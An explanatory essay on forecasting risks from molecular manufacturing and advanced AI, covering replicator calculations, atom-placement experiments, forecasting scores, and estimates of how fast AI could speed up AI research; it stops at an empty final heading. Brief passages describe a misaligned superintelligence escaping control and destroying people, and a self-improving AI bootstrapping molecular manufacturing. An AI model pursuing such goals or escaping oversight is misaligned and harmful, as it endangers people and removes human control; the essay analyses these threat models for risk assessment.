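# How far the dangers of AI and nanotechnology can be predicted

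## What the risks are and what their outcomes depend on

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular manufacturing could each cause a global catastrophe. Neither technology has yet reached the stage that worries them most. For AI, that stage is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, would build large objects using machines that place molecules or atoms at chosen positions. So far, it exists only as designs and some early laboratory experiments. Some people expect one or both technologies to end in disaster almost whatever anyone does, while others think the dangers are too speculative to worry about. Both groups are making forecasts without most of the facts that would settle the matter.

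### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he envisions a programmable "nanofactory" the size of a desktop or larger. Arrays of tiny devices would bind molecules from a cheap feedstock, carry them to a workpiece and bring them together in an order set by a data file. The machine would choose where each reaction happens, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet by chance in solution. Drexler's targets include more than a million operations per second for each device, a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and factories that could double their own number in the same time.

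Experiments are a long way from that. Researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies lower a flat silicon chip onto an upright molecule with two carbon atoms at its tip. The carbons bond to the chip, and the researchers pull the chip away. If the right bond breaks, the carbons stay on the chip. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports an X of 18 carbon atoms drawn this way at four degrees above absolute zero. The kinds of placement counted in the paper succeeded 84 to 97% of the time. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether anyone can close that gap, and a National Research Council committee had concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems.

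The best-known danger comes from replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves from available materials. A nanofactory that makes more nanofactories from a supplied feedstock would be a replicator, but the frightening kind would feed on the open environment. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Drexler's 1986 warning that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. People came to call this "grey goo". Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that grey goo would take deliberate design, and Freitas also thought it highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. Drexler still thinks runaway replicators are physically possible, but he expects other dangers from the technology to be more likely and to come sooner.

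Those other dangers are mostly military, and none of them requires a machine to run out of control. If nanofactories can make whatever modern industry makes, as well as more nanofactories, a state could design, test and mass-produce weapons from a very small industrial base. Open Philanthropy singled out new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A lead of even a few months might give a country a decisive advantage, and a rival that saw this coming would have a reason to race or to strike first. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists a fast arms race leading to global war among its catastrophic risks, along with economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government.

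### Advanced AI

Two dangers of AI get serious attention. An AI could escape its makers' control, or it could do what a malicious user wants. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call the second danger misuse. The system may work exactly as its developers designed it, while a person uses it to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They worry that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a large budget. They call it misalignment when an AI pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. They also describe harms that no single actor intends, such as power slowly concentrating in the hands of whoever controls the systems.

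The argument about loss of control is that somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from human ones, and it becomes extremely powerful and destroys people because doing so is convenient for its goals. This requires no malice, and the physicist Michael Nielsen compares it with the many species that humans have wiped out for convenience. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) finds the argument plausible and notes that well-informed people disagree intensely about it. The disagreement is unsurprising, because the argument assumes that developers fail to give the system the goals they meant to, that its ability turns into power, and that nobody stops the process in time.

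Nielsen himself worries more about what a superintelligence might discover. There may be cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity, which he calls "recipes for ruin", and a system that speeds up science would also speed up the search for them. On this view, even an obedient superintelligence is dangerous. AI that accelerates research could also bring molecular manufacturing closer, and Treder and Phoenix expect molecular manufacturing to lead in turn to "radically enhanced intelligences".

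### Choices, designs and quantities

The outcomes depend on three kinds of unknowns, which differ in what it would take to find them out. Some are social choices that people, companies and governments have yet to make. Some are the algorithms or designs that engineers will settle on. The rest are quantities that nobody has yet been able to calculate or measure.

The safety of nanofactories can depend heavily on social choices. Drexler proposes building them so that they can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Chemists cannot calculate whether manufacturers would accept this limit, or whether rival states would believe one another's promises to keep it. In AI, the comparable choice is whether a company racing its competitors waits for adequate safety tests before releasing a system. Grey and Segerie count this competitive pressure among the factors that make every other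 risk worse.

The error rate of "molecular manufacturing" depends on the design of the tool, and a better design can make an outcome easier to predict as well as more useful. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a second paper from the company that drew the carbon X, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried to leave carbon on bare silicon and succeeded in 107 of 197 tries. In many of the other tries, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They could not have predicted from their calculations which would happen, because the two bonds that competed to break had nearly equal strengths, 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. They then built a new tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom at the crucial joint. It removed silicon in all 163 tries.

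Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of genetic sequences, is an AI example. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. This design decision worked, in that the model does very badly when a user asks it for viruses that infect humans. But the developers also released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that someone could undo the safeguard with further training. How much the design improved safety therefore depended on a social choice about release.

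For a quantity, take the time a replicator needs to copy itself. Freitas calculated how long replicators would need to convert all the carbon in living things, starting from a single machine and ignoring every obstacle. If the population grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in each copying time τ, the total time is

t = τ × ln(final mass / starting mass).

Freitas took a starting mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and a final mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, which makes the logarithm about 76. A copying time of one second then gives 76 seconds, and a copying time of 100 seconds gives 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. The result is much more sensitive to the copying time than to the starting mass. A hundredfold error in the copying time changes the result a hundredfold, while a thousandfold error in the starting mass changes the logarithm by only about 7. Freitas thought a copying time of one second was probably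 unachievable. After accounting for waste heat, he found that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months, which leaves time to notice them.

For AI, a similarly important unmeasured quantity is how much AI speeds up AI research. Whether there will be an intelligence explosion, meaning ever faster AI progress because AI improves AI, depends on this speedup. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider it the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability. They add that AI companies are best placed to track it but have competitive reasons not to share what they find.

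### Unknown for now, or unknowable in advance

Some of this ignorance is temporary. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. According to Nielsen, they believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert, but it reacted. That reaction was already a fact of nature, and the right experiment could have revealed it before the test. The copying time of a particular replicator design is also unknown but could be found by experiment.

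Outcomes are harder to predict when they depend on a decision that nobody has yet faced. Nielsen also recalls Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who, by his account, each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. No measurement taken years earlier would have shown what either man would do. One can study how officers usually behave and estimate a probability, but the remaining uncertainty may last until the decision is made.

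Designs fall somewhere between the other two in how well they can be predicted. Engineers can often calculate or test how a given design behaves. It is harder to predict which designs will exist because, as Nielsen argues, people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of possible technologies, and ideas and institutions influence which ones they look for. More research will therefore reduce the three kinds of ignorance at different rates, and it may not reduce some of that ignorance at all before the event.

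### What a forecast is

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, so the event must be described exactly. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Either date could answer the vaguer question of when AI will overtake humans.

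Hansson (2005) notes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that engineers can estimate how likely an airbag is to fail by counting failures in past collisions. A new technology has no such record, so analysts break an accident into a chain of smaller failures and combine their probabilities. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew can ruin both valves. No one can list all the ways a complex system might fail, and Hansson adds that human behaviour is even harder to predict than the behaviour of components. He compares making decisions about new technology to entering an unexplored jungle, where the odds are not known as they are in roulette. In the worst case, people cannot agree on a model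 or on probabilities, which is called deep uncertainty.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability of war if two rival states both build nanofactories. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because an official who is given only a 20% probability of war cannot tell whether any action open to her would change it.

Calibration and the Brier score are two further ways to judge forecasters. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The Brier score measures the error of each forecast as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across forecasts, and lower is better.

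| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising a forecast from 50% to 90% improves the score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it does not. The higher forecast therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. A forecaster who feels sure without the knowledge to justify it will usually score worse than one who admits to not knowing.

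Scoring of AI forecasts has hardly begun, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. Forecasts of human extinction can never be fully scored, because nobody would be left to record the result if it happened. Trust in such a forecast has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions and on the quality of the argument.

The argument in turn has to get from the unknowns to an overall probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments are as likely as not to impose effective limits on a dangerous technology, and that the chance of disaster is 10% with limits and 90% without. The overall chance is

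0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%.

The overall probability of disaster could reach 95% only if disaster were at least 90% likely even in the futures where governments impose limits. It could fall to 1% only if disaster were at most 2% likely in the futures where they do not. A confident prediction, meaning a claim that an outcome is nearly certain or so unlikely that people can ignore it, therefore requires either knowing which path the world will take or having good reason to think that nearly all the likely paths lead to the same outcome. The question is whether people who do not know the choices, the designs or the quantities have grounds to predict either disaster or safety with confidence.

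## Quantities in molecular manufacturing that cannot yet be calculated

How dangerous molecular manufacturing could become depends largely on four quantities: the error rate (the share of placements that go wrong), the speed of each device, the energy it wastes as heat, and the time a factory or replicator takes to copy itself. If the error rate is too high, nobody could build the machines. If it is low, the copying time affects how long a country would have to respond after a rival builds the first nanofactory, perhaps a year if copying is slow or a day if it is fast.

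### How errors and doublings add up

Suppose a part needs one million placements, any single error ruins it, and errors happen independently. If the chance of an error at each step is *p*, the chance of a perfect part is

(1 − *p*)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000 × *p*).

| Error rate | Parts that come out perfect |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |

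If a part takes a million placements and one placement in 100,000 goes wrong, only about one part in 20,000 would be usable. A factory can do better by catching mistakes early. If it builds the same part from a thousand blocks of a thousand placements each, 99% of the blocks come out perfect. The factory then has to find and discard the bad blocks and join the good ones without making new mistakes, and nobody knows how reliably a machine could do that.

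Small differences in copying time also have large effects. Sixty doublings multiply mass by 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. One replicator of the size Freitas assumed, about as heavy as the smallest living cells, would become two kilograms of replicators. Sixty doublings take 17 hours if each copy takes 1,000 seconds, Drexler's calculated figure for a nanofactory, and 14 months if each copy takes a week. Growth like this eventually stops. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that replicators wear out or suffer damage, and that they may switch to other work once there are enough of them.

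The four quantities also depend on one another. Freitas calculated a copying time of 100 seconds by assuming a replicator of 70 million atoms with two arms, each making a million placements a second. Placing the atoms would take 35 seconds, and he allowed extra time. At one placement a second per arm, this would take more than a year. If one placement in 10 million went wrong, fewer than one copy in a thousand would be perfect. Running the arms faster produces more heat, and heat causes errors. Freitas cites a calculation in which a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvins (about room temperature) and 16% of the time at 1,000 kelvins.

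### The 2006 review

In a law on nanotechnology research, the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*, answers that question. In self-assembly, molecules jostle until they settle into a stable pattern, as water molecules do when they form an ice crystal. The committee found the question easy to answer because companies already made membranes and simple medical sensors by self-assembly. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the yield falls towards zero as products become more complex. The committee therefore took up a broader question that Congress had not asked, whether machines could build complex systems with molecular precision.

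The committee concluded that making large objects would require a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. It found no mistake in Drexler's arguments that machines could achieve this, and it acknowledged that the arguments used accepted science. Its difficulty was a "lack of experimental demonstrations of many of the key underlying concepts". Most of the experiments it could cite involved metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces, where the bonds are weak and the structures last only at very low temperatures. A few had shown some control over the strong bonds that a useful product would need.

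Computer models could not fill this gap. A chemist can calculate that a certain arrangement of atoms would stay in place once assembled, but building it also requires a workable sequence of steps. Every intermediate stage must hold together, and at each step a tool must be able to reach the right spot and produce the intended reaction. The tools would themselves be precise molecular structures that nobody could yet make. The committee's example was a solid object with strong bonds in all three dimensions, which might be easy to build with the right tools, but those tools existed only in models.

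The committee distinguished between what can be "calculated in theory" and what can be "predicted with confidence". A calculation gives the speed or error rate that follows from a design and a set of assumptions. Predicting what real machines will achieve also requires knowing whether the assumptions hold and which designs engineers will manage to build. The committee thought nobody could yet make such predictions reliably. It also could not say which line of research would lead to the machines, and it favoured funding experiments that tested the models.

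This verdict gives little support to the view that the technology is impossible, since the committee gave no probability of failure. The committee also did not examine the more exotic dangers because, according to the preface, it kept to topics with at least some reliable data and considered it premature to assess "futuristic" ones.

### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* use a method called exploratory engineering, in which an engineer works out what is physically possible without predicting what people will build. The engineer chooses a device simple enough to analyse, allows wide safety margins, and uses a pessimistic value wherever a number is uncertain. If the device still works on paper, a real one could probably do at least as well.

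One of Drexler's designs is a robotic arm of about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip moves at one centimetre per second, slower than a walking ant, but each movement covers only 10 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the arm can make a million movements a second. Freitas thought such an arm might move up to a hundred times faster, though it would produce much more heat. A real arm could therefore perform worse than the ideal one and still reach Drexler's figure. The figure supports the claim that physics allows a million movements a second, but a separate calculation is needed to show that each movement would end in the right chemical reaction.

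The method can establish that something is possible and set bounds on how well it could perform, but it cannot predict whether or when anyone will build it, or what it would cost. The National Research Council committee compared Drexler's work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right that rockets could reach space, but he could not have calculated from his equations that the first satellite would go up in 1957, or which country would launch it. The committee also compared Drexler's work to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built and which would hang from cables made of a material that does not yet exist.

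Forecasters cannot yet calculate when molecular manufacturing will arrive, so they usually extrapolate from a trend. The committee noted that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. But it cautioned that silicon transistors stop working as they approach that size, so the industry might lose its reason to keep shrinking them.

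Drexler had replied to this kind of criticism three years before the review, in letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He compared his studies with the calculations on nuclear chain reactions that preceded the Manhattan Project. He explained the missing experiments by arguing that a nanofactory is a large engineering project whose parts must work together, so scattered research projects would not produce one. He thought the United States had made little progress because people wrongly believed the goal was infeasible.

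This is a fair point about why the evidence was thin, and it means that the lack of experiments counted only weakly against the idea. But the numbers are still missing. Drexler said his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but failing to find a mistake in a calculated error rate is not the same as measuring it.

### Freitas's limits on runaway replicators

Freitas used similar calculations to study the danger that replicators could consume the biosphere. The replicators he considered would do so in minutes or hours if unimpeded, so he looked for things that would slow them down.

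Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. Distance would therefore delay their spread after an accident but do little to slow a planned attack. A shortage of certain elements might slow replicators more. The designs Freitas examined contain far more sulfur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer could avoid much of this delay by choosing other materials.

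Heat was the most restrictive limit. The Earth gives off heat faster as it gets warmer, so for any given surface temperature there is a maximum rate at which replicators can add heat of their own. Freitas applied this to the final doubling, when replicators that have already converted half the biosphere convert the rest. The shortest time it can take is

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*),

where *E* is the heat released during that doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, and *P* is the heat from sunlight. The factor ε measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. The table converts some of his results from seconds.

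| Heat released per kilogram built | Final doubling, with about 4°C of warming | Final doubling, with the surface at 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

The entry of 19 months corresponds to the 20 months in Freitas's conclusion. It is based on 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for machines whose designers were not trying hard to save energy. Drexler also thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, if nearly every step could run in reverse with almost no loss. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. However, he estimated that living things use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Replicators that matched them would cut the 19 months to roughly seven.

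Readers raised this problem within weeks. In a message to an online mailing list, "Re: Freitas on Gray Goo", Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed an objection by the programmer Hal Finney. Finney said Freitas had imagined defensive robots able to check every cell on the planet, but replicators less efficient than green plants. In the same discussion, Lorrey (2000) quoted Finney as saying that the 20-month scenario makes no sense, because the replicators cannot avoid detection forever. An attacker who accepts that they will eventually be detected would let them run hot and finish sooner. On a different list, McCluskey (2000) questioned whether the heat would force the replicators to work at higher temperatures.

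These objections are strong because the cautious assumption depends on the claim being made. Someone arguing that a machine would work should assume that it wastes a lot of energy, but someone arguing that a dangerous machine would be slow should assume that it wastes very little. The heat limit is sound physics, but the 20-month figure depends on an efficiency that nobody has measured and on an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

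Early detection would also help only if somebody could act on it. In one of Freitas's examples, where the surface temperature is 300 kelvins, heat begins to slow the replicators when they make up 0.001% of the mass of living things. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. These countermeasures would have to be ready before the replicators appeared.

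### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's machines would never work. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine that places atoms one at a time would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near the reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

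Drexler answered in 2003 that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) also work without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. Living things, which make wood and bone in water, cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took Smalley's reply as a concession. The concession was narrow, because a machine limited to the chemistry of living things would be of little use for building computers or engines.

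Drexler then explained that he was proposing a fixed nanofactory that works without a liquid and uses no enzymes or roaming replicators. Holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong parts apart. He expected that, with suitable molecules, the reactions would be as reliable as a computer's switching between 0 and 1.

Smalley did not believe that positioning molecules was enough to get the intended reaction. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robotic arm controls only a few of their possible movements. Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

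By the end of their debate, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how often mechanical positioning, in a vacuum and without enzymes, produces the intended reaction, and for how many reactions it works. Experiments could test both questions. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on his judgement as a chemist.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies has since tried it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique behind the company's later carbon experiments. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and maps the surface from tiny electric currents. The needle is a poor chemical tool because the exact arrangement of atoms at its tip is hard to know. The company replaces the needle with a flat silicon chip. The researchers use upright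 molecules below the chip both to map it and to react with it, so they know what is on both sides of the gap.

They first used it to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip, which worked in 27 of 28 trials. According to their calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place when the gap is wide. As the chip comes closer, the barrier shrinks and finally disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the molecule. The movement of the chip replaces the heat that gets molecules over such barriers in ordinary chemistry, even at a few degrees above absolute zero.

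Placing carbon was harder, and on bare silicon it worked only 54% of the time. Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot, and brought in the same kind of tool. The carbon ended up where they wanted it in 184 of 197 tries, or 93%. They also attached new pairs of carbon atoms to pairs already in place, building two side-by-side chains of four atoms in four successive placements. The last placement was the least reliable, succeeding in 27 of 32 tries. Multiplying the four success rates gives about 70% for the whole sequence.

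Smalley was wrong about this reaction at least, because the intended product appeared most of the time without water or an enzyme. Drexler's advice to change the conditions also worked, since preparing the surface raised the success rate from 54% to 93%. Smalley's suspicion about the length of the list has not been settled. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, but making the parts of a factory would require far more than this.

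The carbon experiments also illustrate the committee's distinction between calculating and predicting. On the hydrogen-covered surface, as on bare silicon, the two competing bonds had almost the same calculated strength, so the calculations gave no reason to expect a 93% success rate. The researchers learned by experiment which bond usually breaks.

Removing silicon with the redesigned tool has worked even better. Blue and colleagues did 100 of their 163 removals at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain than the 4 kelvins of the other experiments. They removed about ten atoms in sequence to make an L-shaped pit. They could also remove stray silicon atoms left on the surface in the same way, which is a first step towards correcting errors.

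Even without a failure, 163 tries are too few to show that an error rate is low enough for a factory. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tries without a failure. The measured error rates for placing carbon range from 3% to 16%, at least several hundred thousand times too high for the million-placement part to come out perfect 90% of the time.

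The experiments provide no useful estimate of speed. To place one pair of carbon atoms, the researchers bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre and make an image after each step until they see a change. They then move to a fresh molecule, because the first has lost its carbon. Automation should help. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes software that learns by trial and error how to drag carbon monoxide molecules across copper, but the software does not assemble them into a solid object. Reaching a million placements a second would require a different kind of machine.

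The company's results warrant some caution. Blue and colleagues state that they all work or have worked for the company, that it has filed patents on parts of the work, and that the data are not public. Blue's co-authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had long argued that such chemistry was possible. Results from an independent laboratory would make the success rates more convincing.

If the results hold up, researchers now have measured error rates for a few reactions instead of calculated ones. Nobody has measured how much energy a molecular factory would use or how long it would take to copy itself, because nobody has built one.

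## How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Replicators multiply because each one builds more replicators. AI could improve in a similar way if AI systems did the research to make better AI systems, since every improvement would add to the research effort. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether research effort grows faster than this difficulty. That is determined by the return on research effort, meaning how much AI software improves for a given increase in the work that people or machines put into it.

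### From Good to Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, because the gains could shrink with each generation. A machine could design a successor 10% better than itself, the successor could manage only another 5%, and later improvements could become too small to matter.

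In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a few of the neutrons appear after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

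Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take *k* past 1. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could be so exact about AI, but he hoped people could work out whether the equivalent number is below 1, slightly above it or far above it. If it is below 1, millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, the world economy would speed up gradually, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a 2008 debate. If it is far above 1, a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon design proteins, order them from laboratories and use them to start molecular manufacturing.

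In support of the last possibility, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous step. This is some evidence that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, but it is weak evidence about AI, because natural selection and engineering produce improvements in very different ways.

### A model of the feedback

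Researchers now study the question with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research makes an economy more productive. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI can do on a given amount of hardware, and let *R* be the research effort. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *R*^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(−β) × *R*^λ, so if β is above zero, the same effort brings smaller percentage gains as *A* grows.

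While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

*A*^(λ − β).

The returns parameter *r* is the ratio λ/β. As the software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if *r* is less than 1. When λ is 1, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

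*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two months its first two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and if the third takes four and a half papers, four AIs finish it in just over a month.

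Small differences in *r* add up in the same way. Take λ = 1, so that β = 1/*r*. Ten doublings multiply *A* by 1,024. If *r* is 1.2, the growth rate is multiplied by 1,024^(1 − 1/1.2), or about 3.2, and the doubling time falls to about a third. If *r* is 0.8, the growth rate is multiplied by 1,024^(1 − 1/0.8), or about 0.18, and the doubling time grows nearly sixfold. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

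| *r* | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 6 months | about 10 days |

Mathematically, the case with *r* = 1.2 reaches infinity after about nine months. Real software cannot improve without limit, so *r* must eventually fall, and it would be zero at the physical limit of what the hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. They think training such a system will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room to make training more efficient.

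Progress could still be fast if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two, because so many AI researchers could work at once. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in ten months, starting from AI systems that could already replace their own developers.

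### Estimates of the returns parameter

Nobody has yet seen AI do all AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from periods when people did the research. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* is about 1.5.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures effort by the number of tests and converts improvements in play into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other fields, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing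 relevant work, because more detailed data were not available.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.08 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

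The chess interval is calculated from the standard error. All the intervals except the one for SAT solvers include 1, so the data for those four fields are compatible with both acceleration and fading. SAT solvers are much less like modern AI than computer vision is. Epoch AI puts *r* for the whole US economy at about 0.25 to 0.3, so returns to research seem unusually high in software.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Outside chess, each estimate combines a single data point with assumptions made in advance. The vision figure is about the cost of training a system and the reinforcement learning figure is about how many examples a system needs, but the threshold of 1 applies to the cost of running AI researchers. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases a model that includes research effort fits the record of progress no better than one that sets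 λ to zero and ignores effort. In those cases, the data are a poor basis for estimating how much effort matters.

Language models are the systems most likely to automate AI research, and here the result depends on how one counts the effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted published papers on language processing. This gave an interval wholly above 1. They then used growth in staff and computing power at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, weighting computing at two thirds. In continuous yearly rates, computing grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1, so

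*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The count of language papers omits ideas that came from computer vision, and the count based on one company's figures omits the university research that the company draws on. University research has grown more slowly, so including it would raise the second estimate, perhaps above 1.

Eth and Davidson reach higher values by adding gains that the efficiency figures don't include, such as better ways of using a model after training and new abilities. They think each of these might as much as double *r*. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. That range also includes 1, and it rests more on judgement than on measurement.

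### What the model leaves out

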